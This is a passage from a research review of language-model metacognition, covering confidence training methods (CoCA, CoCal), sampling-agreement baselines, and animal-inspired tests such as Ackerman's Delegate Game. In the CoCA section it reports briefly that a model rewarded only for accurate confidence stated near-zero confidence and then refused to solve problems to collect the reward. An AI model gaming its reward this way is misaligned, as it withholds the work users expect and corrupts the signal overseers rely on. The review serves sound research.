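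Training on both judgments together raised the average AUROC on the new subjects by 0.03 and cut the ECE by 0.04 compared with training on ratings alone. This resembles the improvement in Brown's monkeys after several tasks, and the controls have a similar gap. A model that practises two judgments also sees more training examples, so the variety may not have caused the improvement. Joint training also improved GPT-4.1-mini's choices between questions, but Llama's choices were slightly worse than after training on choices alone.

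### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency on distant ones

Steyvers and colleagues based their labels on the agreement among a model's answers. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) used the model's true accuracy as the label, but found that the models still learned to track agreement on unfamiliar material.

Researchers trained ten small open models to read a multiple-choice question and predict, before answering, how likely they were to get it right. This is close to how Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, the medical exam collection MedMCQA, and a set of generated sums. The researchers kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of training and used them for testing.

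Because the questions were multiple-choice, the team could calculate two quantities exactly from the probabilities a model gives to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option is most probable. It equals 1 − H / ln M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of their probabilities. For example, if a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the most probable option is right and 0.01 if that option is wrong. In the second case, a confidence signal that follows accuracy would be near zero, while one that follows consistency would stay high.

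After training, the models' confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on the held-out topics, compared with 0.04 for the confidence they stated before training. To investigate the 0.73 correlation, the team compared how closely confidence followed each quantity.

On the medical questions, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25 percent, the chance of guessing correctly. On the sums, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

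Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to the distance between training and test questions. The held-out arithmetic problems were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training set included easy additions and harder multiplications. Two other results support this explanation. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on exam questions, their confidence followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the less a question resembled its nearest neighbours in the training set, the more closely confidence followed consistency. During training, confidence also began to track consistency before it tracked accuracy.

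They describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, in which the model reads a property of its own state. They describe accuracy tracking as third-person, because the model learns its record on certain topics as an outside observer could. Only the first-person form transferred. Correlation does not change when every confidence value shifts by the same amount, so this finding concerns resolution and not average confidence.

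The label "third-person" fits the exam questions better than the arithmetic problems. An observer who knew only the model's record on multiplication could not tell that it would pick a particular wrong answer to 48,213 × 87. The predictor was trained on 108,000 arithmetic problems, each labelled with the model's accuracy, and may have learned enough arithmetic from them to recognise that the model's favoured option was wrong. That skill would not help it with ophthalmology questions.

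The first-person interpretation also needs a control. Any model is likely to spread its probability over several options when a question is obscure, so a predictor given only the question might estimate consistency fairly well from how obscure the question looks. The team did rule out a simpler objection, that consistency leaks into the confidence signal from the output stage, where the model computes its answer. When they moved the predictor to the middle of the network, confidence still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy.

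### Rewarding confidence before the answer

Reinforcement learning is another way to train confidence. A model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this to train models to state their confidence before solving the problem. Its method, CoCA, scores a group of attempts at the same problem.

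1. Each attempt opens with a number between 0 and 1, followed by a solution.
2. A program checks the solutions. The share that are right becomes the target for the number.
3. The confidence earns a reward of −(stated number − target)². If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 0.75, and an attempt that opened with 0.9 gets −0.0225.
4. The solution earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

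Each reward affects only the part of the text it concerns. The target changes as the model improves, whereas a predictor trained on a fixed set of graded answers would learn about an older version of the model.

The two rewards have to be applied at the same time. When Li and colleagues rewarded a model first for right answers and then only for accurate confidence, it learned to state a confidence such as 0.003 and then refuse to solve the problem. This earned almost the full confidence reward, because the model reported almost no chance of being right and never gave a right answer.

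In the main experiments, models were trained only on mathematics and then tested on programming and factual questions. The table gives AUROC and ECE, averaged over the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The question-only predictor is a separate copy of the smallest version, trained to predict from the question whether the main model will succeed.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics (in training) | Programming (new) | Factual questions (new) |
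|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, untrained | 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.54 / 0.31 | 0.58 / 0.65 |
| Question-only predictor | 0.79 / 0.19 | 0.61 / 0.28 | 0.62 / 0.23 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.77 / 0.11 | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.62 / 0.32 |
| CoCA | 0.80 / 0.09 | 0.70 / 0.18 | 0.71 / 0.16 |

On mathematics, the question-only predictor ranked answers as well as CoCA did, so success there is not evidence that a model uses private information. On the new subjects, CoCA was clearly better in both resolution and level of confidence.

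At least part of CoCA's lead must come from its training method rather than from the model's access to its own knowledge. In the smallest version, the question-only predictor started out as the same model, yet CoCA still led it by 0.72 to 0.63 on programming and by 0.71 to 0.63 on factual questions. The comparison is also inexact, because the CoCA version of that model solved 47 percent of the programming problems, while the version that the predictor was judging solved 57 percent.

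Confidence scores that separated correct answers from incorrect ones were not always accurate as probabilities. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.72 but a Brier score of 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always reporting 50 percent confidence. The mathematics averages also need caution because they include two competition sets of only 30 problems each. The same model solved just one problem in one of these sets, so its AUROC of 0.40 there depends on a single correct answer.

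Two further experiments make it unlikely that the models learned a rule specific to mathematics. A Llama model trained on mathematics had an AUROC of 0.78 there, 0.75 on programming and 0.74 on factual questions. The largest Qwen model, trained on programming instead, did worse on programming (0.71) than on mathematics and factual questions (both 0.76). The question-only predictor for that model scored 0.60, 0.66 and 0.55.

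Li and colleagues compared two training methods that scored almost equally on mathematics, the training subject, but transferred very differently to programming. When they applied one combined reward to the whole response, the AUROC was 0.74 on mathematics and 0.52 on programming. With separate rewards, it was 0.73 on mathematics and 0.74 on programming.

### A companion that learns from the model's practice

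In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small separate network, the companion, to judge a model's answers from its internal states. Their method, CoCal, does not change the model's own reports. The companion is effectively a probe, with several layers where Cencerrado and colleagues used a single direction. The new part of the method is the companion's training data.

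While a model practises mathematics by reinforcement learning, a program marks every attempt. Ni and colleagues saved the mark and the model's internal states for about 246,000 attempts and trained the companion on them in the order they occurred. The training data therefore included errors from the model's early practice as well as its later successes. In the version described here, a wrong attempt was labelled 0, and a right one was labelled with the share of the model's eight attempts at that problem that were right. For comparison, the team trained an identical companion on the same number of attempts by the finished model.

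They then tested everything on five sets of factual questions without further training. The table gives AUROC and ECE for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters.

| Source of confidence | Mathematics (in training) | Factual questions (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, no confidence training | 0.72 / 0.34 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Stated, rewarded during practice | 0.86 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.35 |
| Companion trained on the finished model | 0.88 / 0.12 | 0.65 / 0.18 |
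| CoCal companion | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.10 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.90 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.32 |

The second row comes from RLCR, an earlier method that rewards the model for right answers and accurate confidence together. RLCR also left the model 9.9 percentage points less accurate on mathematics than practice without confidence training did.

CoCal's ECE was the same on mathematics problems and factual questions, but its AUROC dropped from 0.88 to 0.73. This reverses the usual pattern, in which a model's confidence ranks its answers well but is poorly calibrated. The model was right on 64 percent of the mathematics problems and 31 percent of the factual questions. Stating 64 percent confidence for every factual question would have given an average ECE of about 0.33 over the five sets, and stating 31 percent would have given about 0.12. So most of CoCal's gain in ECE comes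 from having the right average confidence on factual questions, even though it had not seen any.

The gain may be partly luck. Ni and colleagues found that the companion trained throughout practice had seen more errors than the other one and generally gave lower confidence, which is more accurate on subjects where the model is usually wrong. On WebQuestions, the easiest of the five sets, the model was right 57 percent of the time, but CoCal's average confidence was only 44 percent. However, generally lower confidence cannot explain the better ranking.

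Much of the signal that transferred came from the response. A version trained to read only the state at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.79 on mathematics and 0.65 on factual questions, and its ECE on factual questions was 0.27. Even with access to the model's own state, it ranked factual questions little better than Li and colleagues' question-only predictor did with other models and test sets. The full companion also reads the answer, so the fair outside comparison would be a separate model that reads both the question and the answer. Ni and colleagues did not test one.

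### Agreement among repeated answers

The method in the last row of the CoCal table needed no training. Ni and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and counted how many answers matched the one under test. On factual questions, this ranked answers as well as the companion did. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison for their largest model, using the size of the biggest group of matching answers as its confidence. Agreement had a higher AUROC than CoCA on factual questions (0.75 versus 0.70) and a lower one on programming (0.69 versus 0.74).

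Compared with this baseline, training on one subject added little or no resolution on factual questions. However, CoCA needs only about 10 tokens to state its confidence in a factual answer, while sampling needed about 1,700. CoCal's confidence was also much better calibrated than agreement, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 against 0.32.

This fits what Yax and colleagues found inside the trained models. If confidence on unfamiliar questions mostly follows how concentrated a model's answers are, then a trained model estimates in one step what repeated sampling would show and, like sampling, will miss errors that the model makes every time.

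Agreement among a model's answers is not visible in the question, but anyone who can ask the model the question ten times can measure it. To test whether agreement reflects something particular to the model, a researcher could use agreement among the answers of a different model of similar ability to predict the first model's errors. If this predicted the errors as well as the first model's own agreement does, the signal that transfers would be the general difficulty of the question. If it were clearly worse, the signal would have to include something about what the first model knows.

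## Animal-style tests on language models and how far the comparison holds, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tested whether language models' decisions followed the models' own uncertainty. They let the models skip a question or bet on an answer, as in experiments with monkeys, usually without training them for it.

### The Delegate Game

Language models are trained on many descriptions of human doubt and could repeat them without monitoring their own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore ignored models' self-reports and used the logic of the animal experiments. In the Delegate Game, a model decides whether to answer a question or pass it to a teammate.

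1. The model first answers every question once. Ackerman records the answers and, where the developer provides them, the probabilities of the options.
2. The game opens with a record of 50 other questions from the same set. In the example Ackerman prints, the model sees its own answers without marks. It also sees whether the teammate got each question right, but not the teammate's answers.
3. The model then gets a new question and either answers it or delegates it. Its instructions are to maximize the team's number of correct answers.
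4. Ackerman compares these decisions with the model's results in step 1.

If the teammate is right on a share t of the questions, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above t. The teammate's record sets the threshold, as the sure pellet did for Brown's monkeys. Ackerman also hoped that watching a player with different strengths would discourage models from guessing which questions people find hard.

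Ackerman tested sixteen models from six companies, including two both with and without a reasoning step. The models were released between February 2024 and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science problems, and SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. Ackerman used a multiple-choice and a short-answer version of each.

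A model could do well by delegating questions that look hard to anyone. To account for this, Ackerman used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after removing what other variables explain. Ackerman controlled for topic, answer type or human-rated difficulty, question length, and the share of non-alphabetic characters in the question. Where probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

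### How closely the decisions followed uncertainty

Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong in step 1, but the highest partial correlation was only 0.3, and few models showed a reliable effect on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better. The correlation was stronger when Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model on the multiple-choice sets.

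A correlation of 0.3 between a model's decisions to answer or delegate and its correctness is stronger than it looks, because the model's confidence only partly predicts whether it is right. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on 50 questions and a 30 percent chance on another 50, and its teammate is right half the time on both groups. The best policy is to answer the first 50 and delegate the rest. The team then expects 60 correct answers instead of 50, but the correlation between decision and correctness is only 0.40. The model's confidence in this example has an AUROC of 0.70, and Ackerman found values between 0.5 and 0.75 for the models' answer probabilities.

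Most models still used their signal badly. In the large majority of cases, the team did worse than its better player would have alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored both of its players, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. Some models hardly delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and GPT-5 delegated the least.

Public cues often predicted delegation as well as the model's own uncertainty did, and models sometimes used them in the wrong direction. Nearly 30 percent of the surface features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they were more accurate than average on them.

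Ackerman's controls may also have missed some public cues. Topic and length are coarse descriptions of a question, and an outside predictor trained on a model's record could detect finer signs of difficulty. Another model's entropy on the same questions would also have been a useful control.

To address response competition, Ackerman ran a version in which the model only chose between answering and delegating, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The relation with entropy weakened but generally remained. Another version removed the teammate and let the model pass, with one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. The results were broadly similar, but passing followed the model's estimate of general difficulty more closely than delegating had.

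### Changing an answer the model cannot see

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model gets a question from step 1 again, without seeing its earlier answer. It is told that the answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asked for a different one. To avoid repeating itself, the model has to work out which answer it would have given.

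Models also change answers for no good reason, so Ackerman ran a version with a neutral prompt, which said that the earlier response had been lost. The score is the increase in the rate of changed answers from the neutral prompt to the test prompt, divided by the largest possible increase. If a model changes 20 percent of its answers after the neutral prompt and 50 percent after the test prompt, its score is (50 − 20) / (100 − 20), or 0.375. The best models scored about half of the maximum.

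A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked whether models stayed above chance on questions they had missed, whether they switched to their earlier second choice, and whether their answers became more scattered. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both multiple-choice sets.

The earlier answer is not in the prompt, so it is a private cue, unlike the look of a question. But a model could succeed by avoiding whichever option it currently favors, without representing that option as its own earlier answer. The game also tests knowledge of an answer rather than confidence in it, so it provides little evidence on whether an uncertainty response transfers.

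### Skipping, withdrawing and betting

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a test closer to the decline response. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o was right on 63.7 percent of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6 percent of the questions and was right on 69.1 percent of those it answered.

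GPT-4o's answer probabilities from the first round predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of outside information. But the gain in accuracy from abstaining was small for such a good signal. On a separate set of questions, these probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If GPT-4o had skipped the same number of questions, starting with those it was least confident about, it would have answered roughly 94 percent of the rest correctly, assuming that confidence is normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers.

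The abstain option appeared beside the answers, so response competition fits the main result well. Kumaran and colleagues reply that, in all four models, the confidence a model stated in a separate prompt also predicted abstention beyond what its answer probabilities predicted.

Researchers changed the activations of one model, Gemma 3, along a direction meant to represent confidence. Abstention fell from 66.5 percent at one extreme to 7.0 percent at the other. They had found the direction by comparing trials where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with trials where the preference was slight. The direction therefore partly encoded how strongly the model favored abstaining, which makes its effect on abstention less surprising.

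*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) used a design more like the wager. Twenty models answered 524 questions in six kinds of task, including learning rules about invented words, reasoning about other people's beliefs and comparing magnitudes. In five of the six, the model then chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer, and whether to bet on it. The score is the share of wrong answers withdrawn minus the share of right answers withdrawn. Because keeping or withdrawing is a yes-or-no signal, the AUROC equals one half plus half the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 39.4 points, or an AUROC of 0.70.

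Twelve of the twenty models behaved differently from one task to another. Sonnet 4.6, for instance, scored 8.3 on the invented words and 93.0 on magnitudes. This is weaker evidence that monitoring is specific to each domain than it appears, because Sonnet got only two of the 88 magnitude questions wrong. A model would get the same score by withdrawing both errors and six of the 86 right answers. GLM-5's jump from 0 to 59.1 likewise depends on five errors. Cacioli acknowledges that each score comes from a single run and may partly reflect noise.

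### Old responses on new tasks, and new responses on old tasks

Ackerman describes the games as requiring models to use "arbitrary and novel responses". The models had to use a response they had never practised on familiar kinds of question, whereas Brown's monkeys used a familiar thumbs-down symbol on a task where they had never used it. Requiring a new response rules out the possibility that models skip particular questions out of a habit learned through rewards, but it does not test whether a response learned on one task works on another. The studies that trained models to report confidence on some subjects and tested them on others are closer to the monkey work in this respect.

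| Point of comparison | Monkey transfer tests | Models trained to report confidence | Ackerman's Delegate Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is new | The combination of a practised response and another task | The subject matter, for the confidence response | The response |
| Experience of the task itself | Usually practised without the response | Probably plenty, from the original training text | Probably plenty, from the original training text |
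| Feedback during the test | Usually after each answer | None | On the teammate's earlier answers only |
| Subjects | 2 to 8 animals | 1 to 10 models | 16 models |
| Score | Declining on easy and hard trials, or correlation of bets with accuracy | AUROC and calibration | Partial correlation with earlier correctness or entropy |
| Public cues that may remain | Hesitation, attentiveness, ease of seeing | Topic and wording | Topic and wording, partly controlled |

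Experimenters could record most of a laboratory monkey's earlier experience with a "new" task, but nobody can list everything in a language model's training text. That text probably includes legal and medical questions, along with people's remarks about which of these are difficult. A model that has never practised rating its legal answers may therefore still have learned that tax law is hard.

The clearest advantage of the model tests is that every question counts as a first trial, because the model gets no feedback. The tests also yield far more data per subject. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, collected 10,000 to 20,000 judgments per task from each of three models, whereas one of Brown's sessions had 180 trials. Independent subjects are harder to count, because sixteen models trained on much of the same text, several of them from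 the same company, are less independent than sixteen animals.

The monkey and model studies also use different scores, so the sizes of those scores can't safely be compared. Servajean and Servajean recommend metacognitive efficiency, the ratio that Cai and colleagues used with monkeys. All three models had ratios between 0.5 and 1 on sorting sentences by sentiment, telling speech from writing and detecting a missing "the". Researchers could use this measure for both monkeys and models if the task has two possible answers.

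The other cues also differ between animals and models. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty when choices are more difficult* suggests studying separately whether an animal wavers when it is unsure, whether it can use its own wavering as a cue, and how easily it learns to do so. A model that answers in a single token has nothing like wavering, because it does the same amount of computation for an easy question as for a hard one of the same length. A reasoning model has a visible counterpart in the length of its reasoning. But in a study cited in the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, July 2026), DeepSeek-R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning had been.

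### Thresholds and variety in both subjects

In both monkeys and models, the threshold for expressing uncertainty can be wrong on a new task even when confidence still partly separates right answers from wrong ones. This happened with Brown's monkeys on brightness and with P(IK) on LAMBADA. In Cacioli's tests, DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91 to 99 percent of its answers, almost all of which were correct. Kumaran and colleagues compared four models, which abstained on 27 to 82 percent of the same questions.

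The causes probably differ, perhaps surprise at an unfamiliar screen for the monkeys and a scale fitted to trivia for P(IK). The remedies differ too. Brown required more touches for the sure pellet, while researchers can change a model's threshold by describing the stakes, as Servajean and Servajean did. But models follow such instructions only roughly. GPT-4o, told to abstain only when its confidence was below about 46 percent, still abstained half the time at 80 percent confidence. Gemma 3 hardly abstained at all until Kumaran and colleagues reworded the instructions.

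Monkeys and language models both transferred better after more varied training, but neither Brown's experiments nor those with P(IK) held the total amount of practice constant. The two may also have improved in different ways. Most of the monkeys already declined more hard brightness trials than easy ones, so much of their gain could have come from a better threshold for declining. For P(IK), the ranking itself improved.

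### Where the likeness is thin

A monkey learned what the thumbs-down symbol meant only by earning pellets with it. Ackerman's models read in plain English what delegating does. They had also read many stories in which people ask for help with things they don't know, so the response was new to them but its meaning was familiar. The models' success therefore shows that they can apply a described rule to themselves, whereas a monkey's success shows what it learned from reward.

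Transfer is more surprising in an animal than in a language model. *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains* lists many failures. One capuchin learned to solve a trap problem but could not solve it when the trap was rotated 180 degrees, and four species of great ape failed to apply what they had learned from one trap problem to another. The article treats metacognitive tasks as an exception. A language model has already learned many tasks from the same body of text, so a modest transfer of confidence is less surprising, and a failure to transfer is more informative.

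The same monkey both answers and declines questions, whereas in tests of language models separate systems sometimes do these tasks. Yax and colleagues trained an altered copy of each model to predict the original's accuracy. The copy began with the original's knowledge, but by the time of the test it was a separate system, and the alteration had left it unable to answer the questions.

Steyvers and Peters find the comparison stronger in some respects. They liken confidence read from a model's token probabilities to the behaviour of rats that wait longer for food when a decision is more likely to be right, since neither requires a verbal report. They also note that agreement among a model's repeated answers resembles the source of human confidence in one theory, which holds that people feel sure when the answers that come to mind agree. Both people and models can improve with training.

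Steyvers and Peters think that human confidence rests on a second-order representation, a separate evaluation of the process that produced the answer, which a model may not form unless a prompt asks for it. In people, some monitoring processes seem to serve several domains and others only one. Steyvers and Peters consider it increasingly urgent to find out whether monitoring in models is general or limited to particular domains, as people use them for more kinds of work.

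Liu and colleagues classify Ackerman's games as tests inspired by animal research and think the results suggest that self-assessment may depend on the task. They conclude that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. They also write that, to their knowledge, no one has considered whether a single mechanism governs metacognition in all domains. This claim overlooks the probe experiments of Orgad and colleagues, which addressed a very similar question.

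In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) draw a warning from the animal debate. Critics explained the early results without self-monitoring, and Singh and colleagues think progress came only when neural evidence was added to the behavioural evidence. They re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did. This does not refute Ackerman, whose games they did not test, but it shows why a control for public cues should use the whole question and not just a list of its features.

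Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, urge researchers not to overstate or understate the similarities between AI systems and animals. Giving both the same tests in the same order would help.

### A closer match to the monkey experiments

Tests on language models could follow the order-memory study by Templer and colleagues. The researchers first checked that the monkeys still declined hard trials on earlier tasks. They then ran a session of the order task alone to make sure that accuracy was between 60 and 80 percent, and added the decline symbol only after that.

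A version for language models could run as follows.

1. **Teach the primary tasks.** Researchers train a model on all the tasks, including the one kept for the transfer test, until it gets 60 to 80 percent right on each. There are then enough errors to predict.
2. **Train the decline response on some of them.** The response is an arbitrary symbol that no prompt explains. A right answer earns two points, a wrong one nothing and the symbol one, as in Brown's experiments, so the model should decline when its chance of being right is below one half. It chooses before it answers, which removes response competition.
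3. **Vary the number of training tasks.** Separate copies of the model learn the response on one, two or four tasks, with the same total number of trials. The researchers also vary which tasks these are and the order in which they come. This would separate variety from practice.
4. **Stop all learning and offer the symbol on the remaining task.** Each question appears in a fresh conversation without feedback, so every trial is a first trial.
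5. **Ask every question again without the symbol.** This shows whether the model would have been right on the trials it declined.

The main score would be the AUROC of the probability the model gives to the decline symbol. This would show whether the model's ranking of questions had carried over to the new task, even if it declined every one. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.016. The score could be compared with that of a copy trained to decline on the new task itself, and with the AUROC of the probabilities the model gives to its own answers.

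The harder problem is finding an unfamiliar task whose questions don't show how difficult they are. Hampton solved this for monkeys by leaving out the picture they were supposed to remember. For a model, researchers could invent several thousand people and put their birth years into its training text, some once, some five times and some fifty times. Every test question would ask when one of these people was born, so neither the topic nor the wording would reveal which years the model had learned.

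Two copies of the model could learn about the same people, with the number of repetitions per person assigned at random for each copy. If each copy's decisions to decline matched its own errors much better than the other copy's errors, general difficulty could not be the reason. Kadavath and colleagues made a similar comparison using two models trained on different collections of text, but this design would be cleaner.

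A copy might still decline only because a name is unfamiliar, regardless of whether it can give the birth year. To test this, the researchers could include people whose names appear fifty times in the training text, but never with a birth year. A model that relied on name familiarity would attempt those questions and get them wrong.
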